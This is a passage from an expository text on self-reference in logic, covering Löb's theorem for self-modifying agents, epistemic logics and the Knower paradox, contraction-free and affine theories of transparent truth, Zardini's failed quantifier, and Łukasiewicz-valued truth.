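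Their more substantial theorem concerns an agent that makes each decision separately. The agent knows that its later choices will come from the same decision procedure, but not what they will be, so the result respects the Vingean principle. The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one situation, and the agent's separate decisions must not work against each other. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew which choice was best. Demski and colleagues compare this last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. They present their proofs as sketches and leave open how to extend the results to agents that lack the time to work out all the consequences of their beliefs.

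The limit still applies to agents that insist on proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses self-improving AI systems, takes the Löbian obstacle to rule out full certification of a successor. It accepts approximate trust in the successor over a limited period instead of attempting exact self-verification.

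## Logics of knowledge and belief for agents that can refer to themselves

Philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists describe rational agents with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic, the logic of belief. Most logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. This axiom has the same form as the reflection schema, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove for its own proofs. The axiom causes no trouble until the agent has sentences about whether it knows or believes those very sentences. Löb's theorem and the Curry argument then apply to knowledge and belief as they do to proof.

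### Smullyan's reasoners

Raymond Smullyan's 1986 paper *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* works out the comparison between mathematical systems and reasoners. For a mathematical system, B(A) means that the system proves A, but Smullyan read it as "the reasoner believes A". A theorem about what a system can prove about its own proofs then becomes a theorem about what a reasoner can believe about its own beliefs.

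Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* (1987) turns these theorems into puzzles set on an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A visitor who believes these rules has come to the island for a cure. A native says that if the visitor ever believes the native is a knight, the cure will work. Let k be "the native is a knight" and W be "the cure will work". The native is a knight exactly if the statement is true, so the visitor believes k ↔ (B(k) → W). The visitor gets this equivalence from the native's statement, whereas in arithmetic such a sentence has to be constructed by diagonalization.

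Suppose the visitor also trusts a doctor who has said that the cure will work if the visitor believes it will. The visitor can reason as follows: "If I come to believe that the native is a knight, I will believe the native's statement, and I will also believe that I believe the native is a knight. So I will believe that the cure will work, and then it will, as my doctor told me. Therefore, if I believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work. That is what the native said, so the native is a knight. I now believe this, so the cure will work."

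This is Löb's theorem for beliefs. The visitor has to be what Smullyan calls a reasoner of type 4. Such a reasoner believes all the laws of classical propositional logic and draws conclusions by detachment. Whenever it believes A, it also believes that it believes A, and it believes that it reasons in these ways. A reasoner is reflexive if for every sentence A there is some k for which it believes k ↔ (B(k) → A), so a reflexive reasoner doesn't need a native to supply the sentence.

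Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if it believes B(A) → A for every A, and modest if it believes B(A) → A only when it already believes A. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest, so if such a reasoner were also conceited, it would believe everything.

As in Gödel's second theorem, a consistent modest reasoner cannot believe in its own consistency. Its consistency amounts to B(⊥) → ⊥, where ⊥ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1. *Forever Undecided* adds that such a reasoner is also unable to believe itself inconsistent if it is stable, meaning that it believes A whenever it believes that it believes A. A stable reasoner that believed itself inconsistent would believe B(⊥), and therefore ⊥. A consistent, stable, reflexive reasoner of type 4 can therefore never decide whether it is consistent.

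### The usual axioms

The table lists the principles that the standard logics combine. Each can be stated for knowledge (K) or belief (B), although few logicians would accept the truth axiom for belief. S4 and S5 are logics of knowledge, and KD45 is a logic of belief.

| Principle | In symbols | In words | Logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | K(A → C) → (K(A) → K(C)) | An agent that knows a conditional and its antecedent knows the consequent. | All three |
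| Truth | K(A) → A | What the agent knows is true. | S4, S5 |
| Consistency | B(A) → ¬B(¬A) | An agent that believes A does not also believe not-A. | All three (from truth in S4 and S5) |
| Positive introspection | B(A) → B(B(A)) | An agent that believes A believes that it believes A. | All three |
| Negative introspection | ¬B(A) → B(¬B(A)) | An agent that does not believe A believes that it does not. | S5, KD45 |
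| Necessitation | From a proof of A, infer K(A) | The agent knows every theorem of the logic. | All three |

Distribution, necessitation and positive introspection correspond to the three derivability conditions in the proof of Löb's theorem. The proof's only other requirement is a self-referential sentence L equivalent to B(L) → A. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach calls this a Löb sentence and argues that S4, S5 and KD45 all become inconsistent if they admit such sentences.

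In KD45, the consistency axiom gives ¬B(⊥), which is equivalent to B(⊥) → ⊥. The agent believes this conditional by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥, which contradicts the consistency axiom. In S4, the truth axiom and necessitation give K(K(A) → A) for every A. Löb's theorem then gives K(A), so the agent knows every sentence, true or false. S5 fails in the same way, because positive introspection, though usually not stated as an axiom of S5, follows from truth and negative introspection. Ahrenbach finds the same fault in a 1988 logic by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge and belief. In that logic, the agent believes B(A) → A for every A, so the agent is conceited in Smullyan's sense.

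### Whether these logics need self-reference

A defender of S5 can reply that the logic has no Löb sentences. In standard modal logic, K is an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does. It is not a predicate that applies to a sentence's name, so diagonalization cannot produce a Löb sentence. The logician Richard Montague recommended this treatment in 1963 to save modal logic from paradox.

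Ahrenbach answers that people understand sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", so a logic of human-like knowledge should include them. He adds that epistemic logicians already use self-reference when they define common knowledge by saying that A is common knowledge if A holds and everyone knows that A is common knowledge. The second point is weak because a Löb sentence occurs in its own antecedent, while the sentence being defined in the definition of common knowledge never occurs under a negation or in the antecedent of a conditional. Definitions that meet this restriction are harmless in the usual models.

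Donald Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, notes that an intelligent reasoner needs a self-referential language to represent the thought that it has a false belief. He also finds that once modal logics allow self-reference, they lose their advantage over theories with a knowledge predicate. Patrick Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), shows how this can happen. He starts from a weak arithmetic, adds quantifiers over propositions, and uses sentences instead of numbers as codes for formulas. The resulting system is consistent if the arithmetic is, and it proves a diagonal lemma for operators. Grim concludes that the danger of paradox comes from what a language can express, whether it treats knowledge as an operator or a predicate.

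### Dropping positive introspection

Ahrenbach considers giving up the truth axiom or the consistency axiom. He declines the first because a false sentence could then count as known, and the second because the logic would then merely describe people who contradict themselves. His two logics keep both axioms, along with classical logic, distribution and necessitation, and they add the axiom that an agent believes whatever it knows. They omit both forms of introspection. The first logic has a replacement axiom called reasonable belief:

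B(A) → ¬B(¬K(A))

An agent that believes A does not believe that it fails to know A. Ahrenbach reads this as a requirement that the agent can, from its own point of view, reasonably suppose that it knows A. He rejects the stronger axiom B(A) → B(K(A)), which he calls overconfident belief. That axiom would bring back positive introspection, since an agent that believes it knows A also believes that it believes A.

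The second logic replaces reasonable belief with an axiom called supported belief, B(A) → ¬K(¬K(A)). Ahrenbach presents it as the weaker of the two, but the logics prove the same sentences. Reasonable belief implies supported belief because the agent believes what it knows. For the converse, suppose the agent believes A and also believes that it does not know A. By distribution, it believes the conjunction A ∧ ¬K(A). The agent cannot know this conjunction, because it would then know A and, by the truth axiom, also not know A. The logic proves this, so by necessitation the agent knows that it does not know the conjunction. Supported belief then implies that the agent does not believe the conjunction, so it cannot hold both beliefs, as reasonable belief requires.

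In these logics an agent may believe that it will rain without believing that it believes this, and may know something without knowing that it knows it. It also cannot claim in general that its beliefs amount to knowledge, but it seems to gain much self-trust. The truth axiom and necessitation give K(K(A) → A) for every A, so the agent knows of each sentence that if it knows the sentence, the sentence is true. A modest reasoner can believe this only of sentences it already believes.

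### The Knower paradox

David Kaplan and Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960. As Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (1988), explains, it is a purified form of the surprise examination, a puzzle about a teacher who announces an examination on a day that the students will not know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits John Myhill, in the same year, and gives a version in the style of Curry. It is the argument that makes a classical theory trivial if it adds reflection for its own proofs, with K in place of Prov. Setting it out line by line, with G equivalent to K(G) → P, shows where contraction enters:

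1. K(G) → G (the truth axiom)
2. G → (K(G) → P) (from the choice of G)
3. K(G) → (K(G) → P) (from 1 and 2)
4. K(G) → P (from 3, by the contraction law)
5. G (from 4 and the choice of G)
6. K(G) (from 5, by necessitation)
7. P (from 4 and 6, by detachment)

Apart from chaining the two conditionals at line 3, the derivation uses only the truth axiom, necessitation, contraction and detachment, not introspection or even distribution. Both of Ahrenbach's logics have all the principles it uses, so both prove every sentence once they contain a Löb sentence for knowledge. Removing positive introspection blocks the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but it does not block this derivation, which relies on the truth axiom instead. Without contraction, the derivation would stop at line 3.

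Ahrenbach supports the claim of safety with possible-worlds models, in which the agent knows A at a world if A is true at every world compatible with what it knows there. The truth axiom requires each world to be compatible with what the agent knows at that world. These models show that Löb's theorem does not follow from the axioms, but they cannot contain the Knower's sentence. If P is ⊥, G amounts to "the agent does not know G". If G were false at some world, the agent would know G there, so G would also be true there. G must therefore be true at every world. But then the agent would know G at every world, which would make G false. The models therefore establish only that the logics are consistent without such sentences, which is also true of S4 and S5.

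Montague proved in 1963 that any theory with enough arithmetic is inconsistent if it has a predicate, such as one for knowledge, that satisfies both the truth axiom and necessitation. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) points out that this generalizes Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth predicate, because a truth predicate satisfies both conditions.

### Belief without the truth axiom

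The Knower derivation begins with the truth axiom, which Ahrenbach's belief operator lacks. His axioms for belief nevertheless fail for a different reason, and they would fail even if he gave up the truth axiom for knowledge. Let S be a sentence equivalent to ¬B(S), so that S amounts to "the agent does not believe this sentence":

1. B(S) → ¬B(¬B(S)) (from reasonable belief)
2. B(S) → B(¬B(S)) (from the choice of S, by necessitation and distribution)
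3. ¬B(S) (from 1 and 2)
4. S (from 3 and the choice of S)
5. B(S) (from 4, by necessitation)

Line 1 holds because the agent believes that knowledge entails belief. If it believed that it did not believe S, it would also believe that it did not know S. Reasonable belief rules this out for an agent that believes S. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so an agent with self-referential sentences cannot have reasonable belief either.

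Distribution, consistency and necessitation for belief can be held together without contradiction. A model built in stages shows this. At stage 0 the agent believes nothing, and at each later stage it believes exactly the sentences that were true at the stage before. S is then true at even stages and false at odd ones. Distribution and consistency hold from stage 1 onwards, because the sentences true at any one stage include everything that follows from them by detachment and never include a contradiction. If a sentence is true from some stage onwards, then the sentence saying that the agent believes it is true from the next stage onwards, so necessitation preserves the property of being true from some stage onwards. Since a proof uses necessitation only finitely many times, everything provable has this property. No contradiction is true at any stage, so none is provable.

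An agent with these three principles can still endorse much of its own reasoning. It asserts and believes that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel's second theorem does not apply, because without positive introspection B is not a standard provability predicate. The agent can also adopt B(A) → A for every sentence A that does not mention belief, since such a sentence has the same truth value at every stage. By Löb's theorem, a classical theory cannot do this for its own proofs.

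The agent cannot extend this trust to sentences about its own beliefs. Even if it only believed B(S) → S, without asserting it, it could derive both S and "I do not believe S" within its beliefs. The logic would then prove B(S), and by necessitation B(B(S)), so the agent would believe both that it believes S and that it does not. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) makes the general point that believing in one's own soundness is enough to produce contradictory beliefs, even if one is not in fact sound.

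### Keeping the truth axiom in classical logic

To keep the truth axiom, K(A) → A for every A, one can instead restrict necessitation. At line 6 of the Knower derivation, the agent has to know a sentence whose proof relied on this axiom, so it has to know that its knowledge is true. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) describes a repair that keeps the axiom but weakens the agent's knowledge of it. This repair requires a different kind of model, since necessitation always holds in the usual possible-worlds models.

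*The Rule of Global Necessitation* draws a motive for such a restriction from a lecture by Gödel, who distinguished objective from subjective mathematical knowledge. An empirical argument from outside mathematics might convince mathematicians that mathematics is sound. They could then accept K(A) → A but deny K(K(A) → A), where K(A) means that mathematics can prove A. This position is coherent, but it means that the agent's trust in its own knowledge is not part of that knowledge.

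*A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) uses a single knowledge predicate for all sentences, including those about knowledge, and adds a separate truth predicate. Because knowledge requires truth, K(A) implies "A is true". Inferring A from "A is true" is a further step, which a theory of truth can restrict. The system can also define common knowledge by self-reference.

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a short proof of William Reinhardt's theorem that no machine can know both that its knowledge is true and which program generates that knowledge. The proof takes an arithmetical sentence A that is equivalent to "program e never outputs A". If the machine knows that e is its own program, it knows that A is true exactly when it does not know A. If it also knows that its knowledge is true, it can deduce A, because if A were false, the machine would know A,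 and A would be true. The machine therefore knows A, so program e outputs A and A is false, which contradicts the truth of the machine's knowledge. The language expresses knowledge with an operator K that cannot refer directly to the language's own sentences, so the self-reference comes from the machine's knowledge of its own program.

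## Affine logic with a transparent truth predicate

The repairs described so far keep classical logic and restrict what a reasoner may assert about its proofs or knowledge. Affine logic keeps the principles about truth and drops structural contraction instead. A reasoner may then use each listed assumption at most once, and must list an assumption twice to use it twice. A theory in this logic can have a transparent truth predicate and a Curry sentence for every P without being trivial. It can also assert that detachment preserves truth, which a nontrivial theory of transparent truth cannot do if it keeps both detachment and structural contraction.

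### Rules that count assumptions

In affine logic the assumptions to the left of ⊢ form a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does, so A, A ⊢ C and A ⊢ C are different claims. Every argument starts from claims of the form X, A ⊢ A, where X stands for any unused assumptions. Fjellstad (2025), in *A multiplicative ingredient for ω-inconsistency*, uses the following rules for the conditional and the two kinds of "and". The last row gives the rules for truth.

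| Sentence | How to prove it | How to use it as an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | If X, A ⊢ B, then X ⊢ A → B | If X ⊢ A and Y, B ⊢ C, then X, Y, A → B ⊢ C |
| A ∘ B (fusion) | If X ⊢ A and Y ⊢ B, then X, Y ⊢ A ∘ B | If X, A, B ⊢ C, then X, A ∘ B ⊢ C |
| A ∧ B (ordinary conjunction) | If X ⊢ A and X ⊢ B, then X ⊢ A ∧ B | If X, A ⊢ C or X, B ⊢ C, then X, A ∧ B ⊢ C |
| T(A) | If X ⊢ A, then X ⊢ T(A) | If X, A ⊢ C, then X, T(A) ⊢ C |

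Affine logic also has the cut rule: if X ⊢ A and Y, A ⊢ C, then X, Y ⊢ C. Girard's linear logic has the same rules for these connectives but does not allow unused assumptions, so each assumption must be used exactly once.

To prove A ∘ B, a reasoner has to divide its assumptions between A and B. To prove A ∧ B, it can use all of them for each, but an assumption A ∧ B then gives it only A or only B, whichever it chooses. Suppose a coin buys either a coffee or a tea. Someone with one coin has coffee ∧ tea, because they can buy either, but needs two coins for coffee ∘ tea. A ∘ B always entails A ∧ B, because a reasoner can use one conjunct and leave the other unused, but the converse would require contraction.

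Contraction is not one of the rules, and it cannot be derived from them. If A is a simple sentence, without connectives or T, a cut-free proof of A ⊢ A ∘ A would have to end with the fusion rule. That rule would use the single A for one half, leaving the other half to be proved from no premises, which is impossible. The contraction law fails for a similar reason: detaching A → B from A → (A → B) uses up the only A, and detaching B requires another.

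### Where the Curry argument stops

Nicolai, Piazza and Tesi (2022), in *Non-contractive logics, paradoxes, and multiplicative quantifiers*, study affine logic with these truth rules. Their language allows a name to occur inside the very sentence it names, so it contains a sentence K that is the conditional T(K) → P. The Curry argument then begins as follows:

1. T(K) ⊢ T(K) and P ⊢ P (starting points)
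2. T(K), T(K) → P ⊢ P (from 1, by the rule for using a conditional)
3. T(K), T(K) ⊢ P (from 2, by the truth rule, since T(K) → P is K)

With contraction, line 3 would become T(K) ⊢ P, and the rest of the Curry argument would prove P. In affine logic P follows only from T(K) taken twice, and each application of conditional proof discharges one of the two:

4. T(K) ⊢ T(K) → P (from 3)
5. ⊢ T(K) → (T(K) → P) (from 4)

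The consequent of line 5 is K, so the line amounts to T(K) → K. This is an instance of T(A) → A, which holds for every sentence A, so the argument has proved nothing new.

The limit applies only to assumptions. A reasoner that has proved A from no assumptions can prove it again, so it can prove A ∘ A. If the theory proved K, it could therefore use T(K) any number of times, and P would follow. So the theory cannot prove K unless P is a theorem. When P is an absurdity ⊥, the theory cannot refute K either, because a refutation of K is a proof of K → ⊥, which is interchangeable with K.

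### Eliminating cuts

A proof that the theory is not trivial must rule out every derivation of P, not just the Curry argument. Let P be a simple sentence. No proof without cut can end with ⊢ P, because every starting point has at least one assumption, each rule for using an assumption leaves an assumption on the left, and each rule for proving a sentence yields a compound sentence or one of the form T(A). The remaining step is to show that any proof with cuts can be turned into a proof without them.

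The usual method of eliminating cuts moves each cut upwards until it reaches the steps that introduced the sentence being cut, then replaces it with cuts on the parts of that sentence. If the sentence is T(A), then X ⊢ T(A) came from X ⊢ A, and Y, T(A) ⊢ C came from Y, A ⊢ C, so a cut on A gives X, Y ⊢ C. In a logic without a truth predicate, this process ends because the parts of a sentence are shorter than the whole. That reasoning fails for truth, since T(A) is short but A may have any length. For example, unpacking T(K) gives T(K) → P, which contains T(K) again.

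Nicolai and colleagues measure the size of proofs, ignoring sentence length. A starting point has size 1. Joining two proofs with separate assumptions adds their sizes, proving an ordinary conjunction gives a proof one larger than the bigger of the two used, and every other step adds 1. They show that if X ⊢ A and Y, A ⊢ C have cut-free proofs of sizes m and n, then X, Y ⊢ C has a cut-free proof of size at most m + n. Each replacement of a cut works on smaller proofs than the one before, so the process ends. Replacing a cut on T(A) makes both proofs one step smaller.

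Contraction would invalidate this calculation. If Y, A ⊢ C came from Y, A, A ⊢ C by contraction, the new proof would need two copies of the proof of A, one for each occurrence, and its size could exceed m + n. Ordinary conjunction also produces two copies, but they lie in separate branches, and the measure counts only the larger branch. Andrea Cantini's 2003 proof for a closely related system had difficulty with this case.

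Petersen (2022), in *On Zardini's Rules for Multiplicative Quantification as the Source of Contra(di)ctions*, proposes a test by which a system is truly contraction-free if one can eliminate its cuts without appealing to the complexity of the sentence being cut. The test is useful because, as Petersen observes, new vocabulary can bring contraction into a system that has no contraction rule.

### Grišin's set theory

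Frederic Fitch published a logic without contraction in 1936, but the theory of truth described here derives from Vyacheslav Grišin's work on sets. Grišin showed that affine logic is consistent with naive comprehension, the principle that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. In classical logic, this principle leads to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

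Truth is a special case of membership. Under naive comprehension, "t belongs to the set of things x such that A(x)" is interchangeable with A(t). If the condition A does not mention x, the membership sentence is interchangeable with A, just as T(A) is. Nicolai and colleagues make this precise with a family of rules that yields Grišin's theory when the condition has a variable and the theory of truth when it has none. Affine logic has a decision procedure, a mechanical test of whether a sentence is a theorem. Grišin's theory has none, and whether the theory of truth has one is an open problem.

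According to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), Grišin also showed that the system proves contraction if one adds extensionality, the principle that sets with the same members are identical.

We can infer F(b) from a = b and F(a) by substitution of identicals. Let F(x) be (a = x) ∘ (a = x). Since a = a is a theorem, F(a) is also a theorem, so a = b yields (a = b) ∘ (a = b). Identity statements therefore contract.

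For any sentence A, let a be the set of things x such that A, and let b be the set of all things. If A holds, everything belongs to both sets, so a = b by extensionality. If a = b, then everything belongs to a, so A holds. Every sentence is therefore equivalent to an identity, so every sentence contracts and the Curry argument succeeds.

Without extensionality, Grišin's "sets" are more like properties, since two of them can apply to the same things and still be different. Nicolai and colleagues leave open whether some natural principle about truth would damage the theory of truth in the same way that extensionality damages the theory of sets.

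### What the theory asserts about its own reasoning

The theory contains T(A) whenever it contains A, and it contains T(A) → A for every sentence A, including Curry sentences and the Liar. Its truth predicate is transparent because the rules make A and T(A) follow from each other, and affine logic lets equivalent sentences replace each other inside longer ones. Detachment also holds, as does conditional proof when each application discharges one use of an assumption.

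It can endorse detachment as well:

1. A, A → B ⊢ B (detachment)
2. T(A), T(A → B) ⊢ T(B) (from 1, by the truth rules)
3. T(A) ∘ T(A → B) ⊢ T(B) (from 2, by the rule for fusion)
4. ⊢ (T(A) ∘ T(A → B)) → T(B) (from 3, by conditional proof)

The same derivation works for any valid argument, not only detachment. Whenever B follows from A₁, …, Aₙ, the theory proves that the fusion of "A₁ is true", …, "Aₙ is true" implies "B is true". A reasoner can therefore endorse each valid argument it uses, provided each premise is listed as many times as the argument uses it. Zardini (2011), in *Truth Without Contra(di)ction*, presents a contraction-free theory of truth in which this link between validity and truth holds, and considers it one of the theory's main advantages over its rivals.

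With ordinary conjunction, the same statement would be (T(A) ∧ T(A → B)) → T(B). By transparency, this is equivalent to pseudo modus ponens, and Meyer, Routley and Dunn's derivation would again prove every P, since K ∧ K is equivalent to K in affine logic too. The theory therefore cannot prove every instance of the statement. An attempted proof fails because the assumption T(A) ∧ T(A → B) supplies either conjunct but not both, and detachment requires both.

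The restriction also affects ordinary reasoning from evidence. Suppose that A → B and A both follow from E. In the form of detachment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for theories like this one, B follows from E taken twice. Someone who accepts a single witness's testimony and derives both a conditional and its antecedent from it must therefore count the testimony as two assumptions before drawing the conclusion. A reasoner who has proved E does not have to count it twice.

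Zardini's theory keeps the laws of excluded middle and non-contradiction. Petersen notes that one can define its "A or B" as "if not-A, then B". "A or not-A" then amounts to "if not-A, then not-A", which holds for every sentence, including the Liar. Non-contradiction takes the form "not (A ∘ not-A)". These laws are weaker than they look, because this "or" does not support the usual argument by cases. If C follows from A and also from B, then "A or B" yields only "C or C", and deriving C from that would again require contraction.

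The theory has no predicate for its own proofs, so it cannot yet state the reflection schema. Nicolai and colleagues add an operator □ with the usual rules for provability and find that Löb's theorem holds again. One of those rules lets a single assumption □A replace the two assumptions □A and A. This builds in a form of contraction, which is enough for Löb's argument.

### Using a truth only once

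Zardini argues partly from uniformity that contraction is to blame. In *Getting one for two, or the contractors' bad deal* (2015), he shows that a range of semantic paradoxes all rely on contraction, so a single change to logic deals with them all. He objects that a rival approach implausibly cuts the ties between the conditional and logical consequence.

Uniformity alone does not explain why contraction should fail. It seems odd that someone could be entitled to A but not to A twice over. In 2011, Zardini gave a metaphysical answer, describing the states of affairs that paradoxical sentences express as "unstable". The Liar suggests what this might mean. Supposing that the Liar is true leads to the conclusion that it is not true, and after reaching that conclusion one may not be able to use the supposition again. This fits the way the Curry argument uses its supposition, but it is hard to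 say what instability is apart from the failure of contraction that it is meant to explain.

The view is easier to accept if contraction fails for few sentences. A reasoner may reuse its theorems without limit. It can also add A → (A ∘ A) as an axiom for every sentence A that does not contain the truth predicate. This is safe because there are models with truth-values between 0 and 1 in which those sentences take only the values 0 and 1. Reasoning about numbers or the weather can then proceed as in classical logic, and the number of times a premise is used matters only in reasoning about truth.

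What the reasoner cannot do is mark the difference with a general connective. Linear logic has one, written !A, which supplies A as many times as an argument needs. If A is a theorem, so is !A. Nicolai and colleagues prove that affine logic with this connective becomes inconsistent once one adds the truth rules. They use a version of the Liar, but the argument is easy to give in Curry's form. Let K be the sentence !T(K) → P:

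1. !T(K), !T(K) → P ⊢ P (detachment)
2. !T(K), T(K) ⊢ P (from 1, by the truth rule, since !T(K) → P is K)
3. !T(K) ⊢ P (from 2, since !T(K) can supply both assumptions)
4. K (from 3, by conditional proof)
5. !T(K) (from 4, which makes T(K) a theorem)
6. P (from 4 and 5, by detachment)

So the theory treats some truths as reusable but has no way to say, for an arbitrary sentence, that it is one of them.

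### "All" as an infinite fusion

The consistency proof of Nicolai and colleagues covers a theory with the ordinary quantifier "all", which extends ordinary conjunction. An assumption ∀xA(x) supplies any one instance, at the reasoner's choice. Zardini wanted a different quantifier. He rejects ordinary conjunction as incompatible with his solution to the paradoxes, so his "all" extends fusion:

A(t₀) ∘ A(t₁) ∘ A(t₂) ∘ …

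Here t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on are all the names in the language. Proving such a generalization requires a separate proof of each instance, and the conclusion depends on all the assumptions of all those proofs. When the generalization is used as an assumption, it supplies every instance at once. Nicolai and colleagues report a comparison of the two quantifiers with the English words "any" and "every". Zardini's rules require infinite collections of assumptions and steps with infinitely many premises. His 2011 paper included a proof that one can eliminate cuts from the resulting theory of truth, and hence that the theory is consistent.

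Zardini's consistency proof was wrong, though this took some years to establish. Da Ré and Rosenblatt (2018), in *Contraction, Infinitary Quantifiers, and Omega Paradoxes*, derived a paradox from the quantifier rules without using structural contraction. Their argument adds equations for some arithmetical functions and shows that the resulting theory is omega-inconsistent. Zardini's rule makes such a theory inconsistent, because it lets a theory that proves every instance of a generalization prove the generalization as well. Da Ré and Rosenblatt did not conclude that the consistency proof contained a mistake, since Zardini's own theory had no arithmetic. A referee suggested that the quantifier might involve a hidden form of contraction, but they thought this too hasty.

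Petersen later confirmed the referee's suspicion. The simplest case involves a vacuous quantifier ∀x, where x does not occur in the sentence A that follows it. Then ∀xA is the infinite combination A ∘ A ∘ A ∘ …, and removing one A leaves the same combination, so ∀xA entails A ∘ ∀xA. It therefore behaves like !A, and the six-line derivation above works with ∀x in place of !. Fjellstad and Jan-Fredrik Olsen published a proof of inconsistency along these lines in 2021.

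Banning vacuous quantifiers, which some logicians distrust, would not help, because Petersen replaces A with A ∘ (R(x) → R(x)), which contains the variable and adds only a theorem. He also splits one infinite supply into two by separating even-numbered terms from odd-numbered ones, so a single generalization entails two copies of itself.

Fjellstad traces the triviality to the principle that if everything is A, then "0 is A" holds, fused with "every number after 0 is A". When A does not mention x, "every number after 0 is A" is the same claim as "everything is A", so the principle yields an extra A even though no instance occurs twice in it. Fjellstad compares the reasoning to Hilbert's Grand Hotel, a full hotel with infinitely many rooms that can fit a new guest by moving every guest up one room. He also gives a version of the quantifier whose rules have only finitely many premises. Adding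 transparent truth makes this version trivial in the same way, so the triviality does not depend on infinite proofs.

Nicolai and colleagues trace the error in the consistency proof to a point where Zardini's procedure replaces a step that has infinitely many premises with a step that has one. The original step might show that P(t₀), P(t₁), P(t₂) and so on together entail ∀xP(x). After the replacement, P(t₀) alone would have to entail ∀xP(x), which is not provable. They also show that classical logic can be translated exactly into affine logic with vacuous quantifiers of this kind.

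The quantifier is consistent without a truth predicate. Nicolai and colleagues prove cut elimination for it, but their proof relies on the complexity of the sentences being cut, so it fails Petersen's test and does not extend to transparent truth. It is still not known whether the quantifier is consistent with some weaker truth predicate.

### General claims about one's own proofs

A reasoner needs a quantifier to say "everything I prove is true", and because Zardini's fails, it is left with the ordinary one. In *Restriction by noncontraction*, Zardini (2016) argued that a contraction-free theory of truth can jointly satisfy a set of very plausible principles about statements of the form "all Fs are G", while theories that keep all the structural rules cannot. To the extent that this result depends on his 2011 quantifiers, it has lost its value, because a theory that proves everything satisfies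 every such principle.

With the ordinary quantifier, a reasoner that had proved a generalization such as "everything I prove is true" would be able to apply it to as many proofs as it liked, but a reasoner that only assumed it could apply it to just one. Suppose a mathematician assumes that everything a colleague has proved is true, and needs two of the colleague's results. The assumption supplies either result but not both, so the mathematician has to make it twice. With the fused "all", a single assumption would supply both results together.

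The same difficulty affects the argument by which a theory might prove that all its theorems are true. Suppose the theory has enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, which consist of axioms and steps of detachment. Let H(n) be "every sentence with a proof of at most n lines is true". To get from H(n) to H(n + 1), take a sentence B that comes by detachment from A and A → B. The reasoner uses H(n) once to obtain T(A) and again to obtain T(A → B), and fused truth-preservation then gives T(B). H(n + 1) therefore follows from two uses of H(n), but mathematical induction requires it to follow from one.

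The argument works for any particular number. H(0) is a theorem, so the reasoner can use it twice to prove H(1), then use H(1) twice to prove H(2), and so on. The reasoner can thus prove that its one-line proofs lead to truths, that its two-line proofs do, and so on for each length, but this argument does not let it prove the general statement that its proofs of all lengths lead to truths.

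## Arithmetic with truth in Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic

Łukasiewicz logic contains all the laws of affine logic and more, and it lets a sentence have a value between true and false. Its conditional does not contract, so a theory in this logic can combine classical arithmetic with a transparent truth predicate. The values also make it possible to calculate how true a Curry sentence is. The results are acceptable until the theory generalizes about the truth of infinitely many sentences.

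Jan Łukasiewicz considered statements about undetermined future events neither true nor false, and he devised the three-valued version of his logic for them. The version relevant here uses every real number from 0 (false) to 1 (true) as a truth value, and a sentence is valid only if it always has the value 1.

| Sentence | Value, if A is worth a and B is worth b |
|---|---|
| ¬A | 1 − a |
| A ∧ B | the smaller of a and b |
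| A ∨ B | the larger of a and b |
| A → B | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A ∘ B (fusion) | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| ∀xA(x) | the largest number that is no greater than the value of any instance |
| ∃xA(x) | the smallest number that is no less than the value of any instance |

A conditional has truth value 1 if its consequent's value is at least as high as its antecedent's. Otherwise, its value is 1 minus the amount by which the antecedent's value exceeds the consequent's.

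Let K be a Curry sentence for a falsehood ⊥, which has value 0. If K has value k, then K → ⊥ has value 1 − k. These values must be equal because K is equivalent to K → ⊥, so k is 1/2. K → (K → ⊥) then has value 1, but K → ⊥ has value only 1/2, so the contraction law fails. More generally, if P has value p, a Curry sentence for P has value (1 + p)/2, so it is fully true only if P is.

Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, traces this failure to one entry in Łukasiewicz's three-valued table, which makes a conditional true when both its parts are undecided. One would expect the conditional to be undecided too, and Smith could find no explicit argument for Łukasiewicz's choice. But if it were undecided, the logic would have no valid sentences, not even A → A.

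Pseudo modus ponens fails at the same values. Let A have value 1/2 and B have value 0. Then A → B has value 1/2, and so does A ∧ (A → B), so (A ∧ (A → B)) → B also has value 1/2. But A ∘ (A → B) has value 0, so the fused version, (A ∘ (A → B)) → B, has value 1, as it does for all other values of A and B.

Fusion adds up the amounts by which its parts fall short of 1. When a reasoner detaches B from A and A → B, B can fall short by up to the sum of the two premises' shortfalls. Each use of an assumption that is not fully true can therefore add to the conclusion's shortfall, while an assumption with value 1 adds nothing however often the reasoner uses it. This explains the failure of contraction more concretely than Zardini's unstable states of affairs do.

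Łukasiewicz's logic requires some account of what the intermediate values are. They make sense for vague statements. For example, "if this box is small, so is that smaller one" can be fully true even if neither box is clearly small. It is less clear why a Curry sentence should be half true. Smith can understand a sentence that lacks a settled truth value, but not degrees of being unsettled, and finds Field's remarks on them baffling.

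### Why finitely many values are not enough

The values 0, 1/2 and 1 are enough for K, which can take the value 1/2, but not for a sentence built with Moh's doubled conditional, A → (A → B). Consider a sentence L equivalent to L → (L → ⊥). If L has value k, the nested conditional has value min(1, 2(1 − k)). This equals k only when k is 2/3, so none of the three values works for L.

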